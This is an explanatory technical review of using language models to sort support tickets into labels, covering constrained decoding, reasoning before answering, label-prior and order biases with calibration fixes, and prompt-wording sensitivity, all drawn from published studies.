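Training can also reduce the problem. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes how to train a model for the rules its output must follow. Across three structured-output tasks and three model sizes, this improved greedy masked decoding by an average of 9.8 percentage points. On two of the tasks, the trained models did at least as well as beam search, which keeps several partial answers instead of committing to one. The gain roughly indicates how much plain greedy masking can lose, though the training may also have made the models better at the tasks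 themselves.

### The dispute over output formats

Most experiments on enforcement have used JSON, a text format with named fields, such as `{"reason": "...", "answer": "billing"}`. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an influential early study, tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The models answered in ordinary text or in a structured format requested in the prompt. Three of them also answered in "JSON mode", a setting meant to enforce valid JSON. The researchers averaged scores across different prompt wordings and used another language model to extract the answers.

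The reasoning scores fell sharply for some models. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.6% of a set of school maths problems when it answered in ordinary text, 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON with particular fields, and 29.9% in JSON mode. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, it scored 56.7%, 25.2% and 1.8% in the same three formats. Tam and colleagues found that on this puzzle, the model always put the answer field before the reason field in JSON mode, so it answered before doing any reasoning.

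The score on the maths problems fell from 76.6% to 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON with specified fields. Nothing enforced that format, so these results don't show that masking was at fault. When the prompt still asked for JSON but no longer specified the fields, the score went back up to 74.7%.

The classification results, which matter more for sorting tickets, were mostly better in JSON mode:

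| Task | Gemini 1.5 Flash, text | JSON mode | GPT-3.5 Turbo, text | JSON mode | Llama 3 8B, text | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of 49 diagnoses | 41.6% | 84.9% | 44.1% | 51.9% | 12.0% | 22.6% |
| Topic of a financial text | 63.5% | 66.8% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 60.3% | 54.8% |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 79.9% | 77.8% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.5% | 72.1% |
| Type of stereotype | 68.6% | 67.2% | 72.7% | 78.1% | 65.3% | 74.6% |

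JSON mode beat ordinary text in nine of the twelve comparisons. Tam and colleagues suggest that it helped by narrowing the range of possible answers. This is plausible for the diagnoses, which have long names and many alternatives. But Gemini's accuracy on that task had already risen from 41.6% to 60.3% when the prompt asked for JSON without enforcing it, so enforcement can't explain the whole gain. The sport result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is also weak evidence, because its scores in ordinary text had a standard deviation of 27 points across prompts.

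In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied to the reasoning results on behalf of .txt, a company that makes constrained decoding software. He pointed out that the ordinary-text and JSON-mode prompts differed. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or name the fields. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with his own prompts. With constrained decoding, accuracy rose from 77% to 78% on the maths problems, from 73% to 77% on the letter puzzle and from 41% to 44% on a task about tracking swapped objects.

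Kurt has a commercial interest in this result, and the gains are small. The letter puzzle has only 150 questions, so four percentage points amount to six answers. His prompt for that puzzle also included a solved example, so this wasn't a zero-shot test. His evidence on answer extraction is stronger. On one set of puzzle replies recorded by Tam and colleagues, a strict matching rule gave 35% accuracy, their language-model extractor gave 57%, and a few looser rules gave 61%. The choice of extraction method therefore mattered far more than enforcement did in his own reruns.

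Geng and colleagues repeated the three reasoning tasks with Kurt's prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the unconstrained model with four masking programs:

| Task | No enforcement | Range across four programs |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 50.7% | 51.2–54.0% |
| Swapped objects | 52.6% | 52.6–55.9% |
| School maths | 80.1% | 81.6–83.8% |

None of the four programs lowered the score on any task. Guidance, whose developers also host the benchmark, performed best.

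Nguyen and colleagues ran the broadest matched comparison, using eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten models solved the tasks and one extracted answers. The tasks were school maths, competition maths, and the letter puzzle with four or eight names. For each output format, the researchers kept the prompt the same and switched enforcement on or off. Average scores on school maths and the letter puzzles were the same or higher with enforcement in every comparison.

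Some of the largest gains from enforcing an output format reflect strict scoring. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on school maths when the prompt only asked for JSON, and 86.7% when JSON was enforced. The scoring program rejected any deviation from the exact format, even correct JSON inside the code-block markers often used in chat replies. Many ordinary programs would have accepted such an answer.

The researchers also separated two effects of a mask. It can enforce only the format, or it can also rule out answers that couldn't be right. For the letter puzzle with four names, they added a rule that the answer must have exactly four letters. These are the scores when the models reasoned freely first and then gave their answer in JSON:

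| Model | No enforcement | Format only | Format and four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

In one case, a model correctly listed the last letters of the names as o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". When a rule required four letters, it answered "oyaa". The rule contained no information about the names, so the extra letter came from the model's own probabilities. A label list can help in the same way. If the model would otherwise answer "payments", which isn't on the list, "billing" may well be its next most probable choice.

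Restricting the output gains little if the model already follows the instructions. In the film-review test, restricting it to "Positive" or "Negative" left the accuracy of three models unchanged and raised the fourth's from 94.6% to 94.8%. With greedy decoding and exact matching, the gain from masking can't exceed the share of replies that weren't exact labels. That share varied widely between tasks in the experiments by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, so the company should measure how often its own model gives a reply that isn't on the list before deciding whether restricting the output is worthwhile.

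Two other papers also found little harm from masking itself. *The Format Tax* (2026) measured the accuracy of ten models with four formats. Most open models lost accuracy when they had to produce structured output, but nearly all of the loss came from asking for the format in the prompt, not from masking. Recent closed models lost little or nothing. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which suggests that other differences between the experiments explain some of the earlier losses.

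Nearly all of these matched tests used maths or puzzles. Only the film-review experiment classified texts, and it had just two labels, so the effect on a long list like BANKING77's is largely untested. Masking also can't help with out-of-scope tickets.

### Does reasoning before the label help?

If the mask applies from the first token, the model has to answer without reasoning first. The company can let it reason by putting a reason field before the answer field, or by using a second request to turn a free-form reply into a label. Nguyen and colleagues found that the second request nearly doubles the number of tokens. In January, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had proposed a method that lets the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then applies the mask only to the final answer. In the later tests, this method added fewer than 15 tokens.

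*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested whether reasoning improves the label. It compared direct answers with several reasoning methods on five classification datasets, without solved examples, and ran every configuration five times. The simplest method added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The table shows how many points this raised or lowered macro-F1 on four of the datasets. AG News and SST-2 are the news and film-review sets introduced earlier, TREC sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and iSarcasmEval consists of tweets that may be sarcastic.

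| Model | AG News | TREC | SST-2 | iSarcasmEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +2.9 | +3.3 | +0.1 | +6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Kimi K2 | +2.1 | +0.5 | −1.0 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.7 | +1.1 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | +4.0 | −1.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | +5.6 | −5.9 | −2.3 | +21.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.4 | −9.9 |
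| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 | −5.9 | +0.1 | +18.8 |

Reasoning helped in 22 of these 36 cases, often by less than a point. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.2, which had the best direct scores on most of the datasets. Every model already scored above 90 on film reviews when it answered directly, so there was little room for improvement. On TREC, all four smaller models did worse with reasoning, while four of the five larger ones improved.

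The two biggest gains were on sarcasm, where both models did very poorly when answering directly. Gemma 3 4B classified only 28.6% of the tweets correctly and Qwen3 8B 32.1%, while random guessing would get about half right. Such low scores on a two-label task suggest that the models strongly favoured one label, and reasoning may have helped mainly by weakening that preference.

More elaborate reasoning could sharply lower or raise scores, depending on the task. A "tree of thoughts" method, which explores several lines of reasoning and chooses among them, cut GPT-4o mini's score on AG News from 82.8 to 48.0 but raised Qwen3 8B's score on sarcasm from 32.0 to 67.7.

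Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GTA*, report more consistent gains. They tested Qwen3 4B, a small model with a built-in thinking mode that users can turn on or off, before giving it any training on the tasks:

| Dataset | Categories | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, from very negative to very positive | 5 | 45.9% | 50.6% |
| Requests to a voice assistant | 18 | 69.0% | 71.3% |
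| Emotions in tweets | 6 | 51.2% | 58.0% |
| BBC news articles | 5 | 80.4% | 90.0% |

These results conflict less with those of Guo and colleagues than they seem to. In both studies, a small Qwen3 model gained several points on news topics, and the direct answers that Zeng and colleagues used as a baseline left plenty of room for improvement. The model also learned its thinking mode in training, which may make that mode more dependable than an added line in the prompt. When Guo and colleagues allowed Qwen3 8B a much longer chain of reasoning, its loss on TREC turned into a gain of 1.7 points. But Zeng and colleagues tested thinking on only one model. They also don't show how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from fewer answers outside the label list, so masking might achieve part of it too.

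On this evidence, step-by-step reasoning is most worth trying when a model's direct answers are poor. It also uses more tokens. The efficiency scores that Guo and colleagues give for AG News imply about 2.6 times as many as a direct answer with GPT-5.2 and about 21 times as many with Llama 3.1 8B. Macro-F1 fell by a point with GPT-5.2 and rose by less than a point with Llama.

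## Why do models favour some labels whatever the input says?

Two small models did much worse than guessing on the two-label sarcasm test, probably because they gave most of the tweets the same label. Such a tendency to prefer one label regardless of the input is called a label prior. It can come from the length of the label's name, how common the name is, how many synonyms it has, or the label's letter and place in the list. The prior affects every input similarly, so users can often estimate and remove it without labelled examples. Azizi and colleagues distinguish this prior from a model's tendency to follow a label's name over its definition, which can appear only when the name and definition conflict.

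### Common words outscore rare ones

A language model learns how often words occur as well as where they fit, so a common word starts with an advantage in almost any context. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) ran GPT-3 on DBPedia, a set of short texts in 14 equally common categories. GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across all the categories, how often the model chose a label correlated moderately (0.67) with how often the label's name appears in ordinary text. If the company renamed its billing queue "remittances", the queue would probably receive fewer tickets simply because the word is less common.

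Solved examples in the prompt can also bias a model towards certain labels. GPT-3 tended to repeat the label that appeared most often among the examples, or the one that came last. The version with 2.7 billion parameters classified 36.0% of the DBPedia texts correctly without examples, but only 25.9% with one example. A zero-shot prompt avoids these two biases, but the model still favours labels that are common words.

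### Synonyms split the probability

A model can express the same idea in many ways, and each wording takes some of the probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) called this effect *surface form competition*. Suppose a ticket reports a crash, and the label set includes "account" and "technical" but not "bug" or "error". The model gives "bug" a probability of 0.30, "error" 0.25, "account" 0.10 and "technical" 0.05. "Bug", "error" and "technical" all point to the technical team and together have 0.60, but the classifier compares only the listed labels, so it chooses "account".

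In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed, but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't listed, so "puddle" can score higher. Similarly, when asked which North American country has the most people, GPT-3 scored "USA" above "Canada" but "U.S. of A." below it.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a test for when synonyms can't matter. If the total probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the two best labels, adding all of it to the runner-up wouldn't change the winner. For the ticket about the March payment, 0.10 lies outside the list and the gap between "billing" and "account" is 0.55, so synonyms can't change the choice. For the crash ticket, 0.85 lies outside and the gap is 0.05, so they could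 change it. Naming the permitted labels in the prompt can move probability onto them, but this doesn't always improve accuracy.

Holtzman and colleagues corrected for the effect by dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a short, neutral string. One test item begins "The bar closed because" and offers the answers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave the first a higher probability, although bars usually close at a fixed hour. Dividing each answer's probability by its probability after "because" alone reversed the choice.

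To check that competing wordings caused the problem, they reversed the items and measured the probability of the same sentence about the bar closing after each cause. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" had lowered the log-probability of that answer from about −16 to −20. In the reversed version, the log-probability of the bar sentence was about −12 for both times.

The correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 63.6% to 71.4% on film reviews and from 47.2% to 58.4% on sorting questions by type, but slightly lowered it on AG News. On a set of easy science questions, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Many of the correct answers were stock phrases, so the model's bias towards familiar wording had made it more accurate before the correction.

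### Long names lose, or win after normalisation

Multiplying token probabilities puts long label names at a disadvantage, and length normalisation can favour names with predictable endings. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found both effects when Llama 3.1 8B sorted questions into ten topics. The model chose short names such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often with unadjusted probabilities. Length normalisation made it choose "Business & Finance" too often, because "Finance" is almost certain to follow "Business &".

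The same thing happened when the model sorted film reviews into five grades. The word "positive" or "negative" is more likely after "very" than on its own, so length normalisation led the model to choose "very positive" and "very negative" too often when the prompt contained no solved examples.

### Letters and positions attract answers

If the company lists its options as A, B and C and asks for a letter, every answer is one token long and the model no longer compares the probabilities of the label words themselves. But models also favour some letters over others. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave 1,000 questions from the MMLU knowledge test to Llama 30B, with the correct answers spread evenly over four letters. The model chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%.

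Moving all the correct answers to one letter changed the scores a lot. Llama 30B scored 53.1% on the MMLU test as published, 68.2% when the answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores ranged from 60.9% when the answer was always D to 74.2% when it was always C. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order didn't reduce its bias, and asking it to reason step by step helped only a little.

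A model that often picks option A may prefer either the letter or the first position, and the two are hard to tell apart because A normally comes first. Zheng and colleagues separated them by shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be "C", and, in another test, by removing the letters and asking for the option's text. They measured bias by how much a model's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, shuffling the letters barely changed the bias, but removing them cut it from 5.5 to 1.0. Llama 30B kept a clear bias even without letters.

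They concluded that letters were a main cause and that position effects varied between models and tasks. However, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that position mattered more than the letter on legal questions. The company therefore can't assume that listing label names without letters will remove the bias.

The symbols can also affect accuracy. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) trained a small model to answer with capital letters and tested it on 900 reading-comprehension questions of a kind it hadn't trained on. The model scored 76.1% with capitals, 67.4% with lowercase letters and 59.3% with other symbols. A separate model trained with lowercase letters reached only 69.2%, so training on the format doesn't explain the whole difference. Capital letters probably appeared as answers more often in the pretraining data.

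### Estimating the prior from an empty input

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no labelled data. It assumes that a label's probability is proportional to the product of two parts, the model's prior for the label, b(y), and the support that the input gives it, q(y | x):

P(y | x) ∝ b(y) × q(y | x)

An input with no content, such as "N/A", should support every label equally. Any differences in the model's answer to it must then come from the prior. Dividing by that answer leaves only the support from the input:

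q(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) / P(y | "N/A")

Suppose the company has two labels, and the model gives "billing" 0.7 and "technical" 0.3 when the ticket is "N/A". For a real ticket, it gives them 0.6 and 0.4.

| Label | Score for "N/A" | Score for the ticket | After division | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| billing | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| technical | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.61 |

The decision changes from "billing" to "technical". Although "billing" has the higher score, the ticket made it less likely than it was with no ticket. With two labels, the correction moves the threshold for "billing" from 0.5 to 0.7.

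A shift like this can make a poor classifier much better. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive at the usual threshold of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate. To estimate the prior, Zhao and colleagues averaged the model's answers to "N/A", an empty string and a mask token. These are their zero-shot results for the largest GPT-3 model:

| Dataset | Categories | Accuracy before | After correction |
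|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 43.9% | 73.9% |
| DBPedia | 14 | 22.0% | 59.7% |
| TREC | 6 | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| SST-2 | 2 | 71.6% | 75.8% |
| RTE (entailment) | 2 | 57.8% | 57.8% |

Zhao and colleagues call the method "contextual calibration", but it is meant to remove a bias, not to make the probabilities match how often the model is right.

The choice of filler text for the empty input mattered less than whether the correction was applied. In one test on AG News, accuracy was 48.5% without correction, 57.3% with "abc" as the filler, and about 65% with either "N/A" or random letters.

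However, an input without content isn't always neutral between labels. *LAMPO* (2024) points out that if the labels include "neutral" or "non-hate", that label is a reasonable answer for "N/A". The correction would treat this answer as a bias and make the label harder to choose. The company would have the same problem if it added an "other" queue.

Tasks that compare two texts cause a different problem. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that a model given "N/A" as both the question and the answer tends to judge that they match, because the two strings are identical. With one solved example per category in the prompt, the correction lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S on one such task from 81.2% to 56.9%.

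### Estimating the prior from a batch

Zhou and colleagues estimate the prior from real inputs instead. They run the model on M unlabelled inputs and average the probability of each label:

p̄(y) = (P(y | x₁) + … + P(y | x_M)) / M

The method divides each label's probability by that label's average across the inputs and chooses the label with the highest result. If the model gives "billing" a high probability for almost every ticket, the average is high, so a ticket needs stronger evidence to be labelled "billing". The method adds almost no computation because the model has to process these inputs anyway, and about 10 inputs were enough for good results.

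Across 13 tasks, again with one solved example per category, the batch correction raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4%, while the "N/A" correction lowered it to 62.4%. The larger PaLM 2-L improved from 75.2% to 81.1% with the batch correction and to 77.8% with "N/A". Zhou and colleagues also found gains for PaLM 2-S without solved examples.

The batch method can't tell whether "billing" has a high average because the model favours it or because most tickets really are about billing. Suppose a classifier with no prior always gives the correct label 0.9, and a batch contains 90 billing tickets and 10 technical ones. The average for "billing" is

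0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

and the average for "technical" is 0.18. If the next ticket scores 0.75 for "billing" and 0.25 for "technical", division and rescaling give 0.40 and 0.60, so the ticket goes to the technical team. The classifier had no bias to correct, but the method introduced one against the most common label.

A morning of tickets about one outage would skew a small batch even more. The company could estimate the averages from a batch with equal numbers of each kind of ticket, but it would need to know the labels to assemble one. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the method's inventors list this dependence on the batch as its main limitation. They also offer a version that uses labelled data to adjust the strength of the correction, but it improved average accuracy by only one more point.

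A newer method, presented in *RBCorr* (2026), reduced bias more than the "N/A" and batch corrections in nearly every case. It generally gave the largest accuracy gains on tasks with two or three options, while the batch correction was best with four.

Correcting the prior cannot repair every error. If a model scores "account" above "billing" on billing tickets, and does the reverse on account tickets, raising one label's threshold helps with one group and hurts the other. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) argues that such persistent mistakes are a particular risk when there are many categories.

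### Why the older correction fails on long labels

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested the "N/A" correction on eight datasets whose label names often have several tokens. Their own method normalises each label's probability for length before dividing by the prior, which they average over five empty or neutral inputs. The table gives zero-shot macro-F1 for Llama 3.1 8B on four of the datasets and the average over all eight:

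| Scoring | AG News | DBPedia | BANKING77 | CLINC150 | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted probability | 58.5 | 36.8 | 34.2 | 25.4 | 30.6 |
| Length-normalised | 17.7 | 57.6 | 26.5 | 25.4 | 24.9 |
| Older "N/A" correction | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| Normalised, then corrected | 57.8 | 67.4 | 41.5 | 53.3 | 46.7 |

The older correction apparently made the model choose the same label for every input in a dataset. Its macro-F1 was 10.0 on AG News, which has four equally common categories, and 1.0 on DBPedia, which has 14. A classifier that always gives the same label would get the same scores.

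Zhao and colleagues had used only the first token of each label. Applied to whole labels, their correction divides one product of token probabilities by another. If rⱼ is the number of times more likely the label's jth token is after the real input than after "N/A", the result is

P(y | x) / P(y | "N/A") = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Suppose that any ordinary input sentence makes each token in a label twice as likely as "N/A" does, because the prompt reads more like normal English. A one-token label's score doubles, but a five-token label's score rises 32-fold, even if neither label fits the input. Normalising first takes the nth root of an n-token label's score, so both scores double and length has no effect.

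Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense show this with an absurd label. They gave Llama 3.1 8B three solved examples, then asked it to grade the review "This product has completely changed my life for the better!" The possible labels were the five ordinary grades and the first 60 words of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

| Label | Unadjusted | Length-normalised | Older correction | Normalised, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
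| very positive | 0.13 | 0.20 | about 0 | 0.81 |
| positive | 0.86 | 0.39 | about 0 | 0.14 |
| opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* | about 0 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Only the last method gives "very positive", the correct answer. Length normalisation favours the Dickens passage because a model that has memorised it can predict nearly every word. The older correction divides by the passage's tiny probability after an empty input, so a very small increase in probability produces a huge score.

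The average gain from 30.6 to 46.7 probably overstates what the company would see, because the ticket prompt lists the labels and the prompts in this study didn't. With five solved examples, which covered every label in AG News, the new method scored 78.0 on that dataset, compared with 83.8 for unadjusted probabilities. The new method also needs the probability of every label, but some commercial services return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens.

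A simpler method, also tested without examples, let the model write any label and then used a second model to find the listed label closest in meaning. It scored higher than the new method on BANKING77 (47.2) and CLINC150 (55.9), but its average over the eight datasets was lower, at 40.4.

### Correcting for letters and order

Zheng and colleagues estimate a model's letter prior by rotating the options on a small sample of questions, typically 5%. Over a full set of rotations, each option appears once at each letter, so the options' texts contribute equally to every letter's average log-probability. Any remaining differences between the averages are due to the prior. They then divide the model's probabilities on the other questions by this prior. The estimate combines the model's preferences for letters and for positions, because each letter keeps its position.

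Alternatively, the company can ask about every ticket with the labels in more than one order and combine the probabilities for each label. Using an order and its reverse takes two runs per ticket, while using a full set of rotations takes one run per label for each ticket.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, compared the methods on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. The table covers the tests with at least three options. The second column gives the difference in accuracy between the letters where models did best and worst, and the last gives the change in the share of questions on which a model chose the same wrong option in every order:

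| Method | Gap between letters | Accuracy | Same wrong option every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 points | – | – |
| Letter prior divided out | 9.6 | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Two opposite orders combined | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| Both | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

Dividing out the letter prior barely changed the share of questions whose answer depended on the order. Combining two orders cut that share by about a third, but many of the answers that no longer depended on the order were wrong. A label that stays the same when the company reverses its list can therefore still be wrong.

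Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, combined a label-prior correction with a full set of rotations of the options on two tasks with 20 options each. The rotations lowered the share of answers that changed with the option order from 33% to 14% on one task and 18% on the other, and all eleven models became more accurate on both. If a service returns only text, nobody can divide out a prior. *GYROval* (2026) concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy in that case.

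### Have order and letter effects shrunk?

The order of the options now has little effect on strong models when they answer questions they usually get right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in questions from a law school admission test. The leading models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, changed their answer on 0.5–6.2% of the questions, while the small models changed theirs on 25–30%. Shuffling didn't significantly change any model's accuracy.

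*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) found that Claude had a small but detectable preference for the label A. Over 29,580 runs on escalation scenarios with five options in random order, Claude chose A 22.1% of the time and each of the others between 18.8% and 20.0%, compared with 20% for an even spread. Llama 30B's preference for A over D in 2023 was nearly 19 points.

These studies used different questions, so they can't reliably show a trend over time. Model accuracy may explain much of the difference between their results. Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models changed their answers far less often, and that changes were concentrated where the top two options had similar probabilities. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba on four commercial models that detected position bias only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, the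 models made too few errors for the bias to show.

Order still matters when the choice is hard. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between an original machine-learning research design and a flawed version of it. The models often picked the original in one order but not the other, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the more capable models, showed one of the clearest order effects. A ticket that fits two queues about equally well is a similar case, so reversing the list of labels could still change the model's answer.

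The effect also appears in typed decision models. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) asked Jev to choose between pairs of statements in both orders, and 8.8% of its choices changed in one study and 8.5% in another. Only 1.4% changed when the researchers repeated identical requests, so random variation doesn't explain most of these changes. In the first study Jev leaned towards the second statement, although TypeSafe says the model tends to favour the first option.

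*Maya a1* (2026) tested four open typed models on a question with 12 topics, listed in 24 different orders. Two versions of Laya changed their answer at least once on 35.2% and 26.3% of the items. The figure was 13.0% for a version of Maya trained without shuffled options and 10.7% for one trained with them. Shuffling the options in training removed any detectable difference in accuracy between positions, but some answers still changed with the order.

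Researchers have measured the other priors less in current models. The results for common words and synonyms come from GPT-2 and GPT-3, often with prompts that didn't name the permitted labels. The length effect is better established in newer models. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 32.0 with unadjusted probabilities, barely above the 8B version's 30.6. Their correction raised the 70B model's average to 47.6.

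## How much does the wording of the prompt change the result?

The company could open its ticket prompt with "Sort the support ticket into exactly one category" or with "Which team should handle this ticket?" A person would treat these as the same request, but a model may label some tickets differently depending on the wording. Prompt sensitivity is the spread of a model's accuracy over prompts with the same meaning. Early studies found very large spreads. Later studies attribute much of the spread to vague prompts and strict scoring, but some of it remains when researchers correct both problems.

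### How to measure it

Researchers write several templates, run the same test set through each and compare the accuracies. Suppose five templates for the ticket sorter score 78%, 80%, 81%, 83% and 88%. The range is the highest score minus the lowest, or 10 points, and the standard deviation is 3.4 points. Adding a template can widen the range but never narrow it, so ranges from studies with different numbers of templates are hard to compare.

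Both measures miss changes that cancel out. If two templates each get 80 of 100 tickets right but make their mistakes on different tickets, their accuracies are identical and they disagree about 40 tickets. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, therefore measure sensitivity for each input. If p(y) is the share of templates that give the input label y, and K is the number of labels, then

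S(x) = −(p(y₁) ln p(y₁) + … + p(y_K) ln p(y_K)) / ln K

The result is 0 if all the templates agree and 1 if their answers are spread evenly over the labels. If 20 of 30 templates label a ticket "billing" and the other 10 label it "account", the result is 0.58. The company can calculate it without knowing the right answers.

The effect of a prompt's wording seems to depend mostly on the individual input. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models and found that the interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variability per example. A single template was rarely the best or worst for every input. Changing the template is therefore likely to correct some classifications and introduce errors in others.

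### Early results on formatting

The best-known early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), changed only the layout of the prompt. It varied separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 accuracy points. The largest gap in the study was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B.

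The prompt's format could also change which model looked better. If either the 13B or the 70B version of Llama 2 led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a second format. These prompts contained one or five solved examples, so the figures don't directly measure zero-shot sensitivity.

### Minimal prompts and full instructions

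Many of these early experiments used prompts that hardly described the task. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the sensitivity to wording comes from this vagueness. They wrote or collected ten minimal prompts and ten instruction prompts for each of three datasets (SST-2, AG News and the MMLU knowledge test). A minimal prompt for a film review adds only "All in all, the film was" after the text. An instruction prompt names the task, lists the labels "negative" and "positive", and usually tells the model to use only those options.

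The study tested the prompts on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B. It read the label both from the first-token probabilities and, separately, from up to 50 tokens of generated text. A written answer counted only if it contained exactly one of the labels. The table gives mean accuracy over ten prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, with the standard deviation in brackets.

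| Version and dataset | Readout | Minimal prompts | Instruction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, SST-2 | First token | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| Base, SST-2 | Written answer | 4.1% (3.6) | 72.7% (21.3) |
| Base, MMLU | First token | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
| Instruction-tuned, SST-2 | Written answer | 14.2% (15.4) | 91.3% (1.3) |
| Instruction-tuned, MMLU | First token | 51.2% (20.7) | 68.9% (0.7) |

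After "All in all, the film was", the model often went on describing the film without using either label, so the very low scores for written answers don't mean that it misjudged the reviews. Instructions alone weren't enough for the base model, whose scores for written answers still varied by 21 points, compared with little more than one for the instruction-tuned version.

Instructions didn't always help the first-token readout. On AG News, the base version of Llama 3.1 averaged 62.9% with instruction prompts and between 66% and 75% with minimal ones. The base version of Llama 3.2 also did worse on film reviews, scoring 77.6% with instructions and 82.6% without them, and its standard deviation rose from 5.1 to 11.9 points with instructions. Pecher and colleagues suspect problems with the dataset and the models. A label prior is another possible cause, since the science and technology label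 got a much lower average probability than the other three. But correcting for the prior with an empty input lowered the AG News score further, from 62.9% to 54.9%.

### What the label probabilities reveal

Across the experiments, minimal prompts often produced label probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and Pecher and colleagues argue that choosing between such small numbers is close to random. On AG News, for example, the base version of Llama 3.1 gave each of the four label words an average probability of 0.00005 to 0.00025 with minimal prompts, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 with instruction prompts.

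With the minimal prompts, accuracy on AG News was at least 66%, compared with 25% for guessing among four equally common categories. A model can give every label a small probability and still rank the right one highest, although a slight change in wording may then more easily change the ranking.

Label probabilities were more useful for comparing prompts of the same kind. When Pecher and colleagues split each set of ten prompts at its average label probability, the prompts above the average were more accurate in every comparison. For Llama 3.1 on film reviews, the minimal prompts above the average scored 74.2% and those below it 61.8%. The company could use label probabilities to shortlist templates of the same kind before it has any labelled tickets. It shouldn't use them to choose between a minimal prompt and an instruction prompt, because on AG News instructions raised the label probabilities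 several hundredfold but lowered accuracy.

### Where in the model does wording matter?

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which produces a set of numbers called activations. Pecher and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct label from the activations of each layer. If the probe predicts accurately, the activations contain the information needed to classify the text, whether or not the model uses it.

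The probes did well on the middle layers with both kinds of prompt, and instruction prompts usually had only a slight advantage. Accuracy generally peaked around layer 20, then fell to roughly chance level in the last layers. Pecher and colleagues conclude that the models can work out the answer from a vague prompt but fail to turn it into the right output in the final layers.

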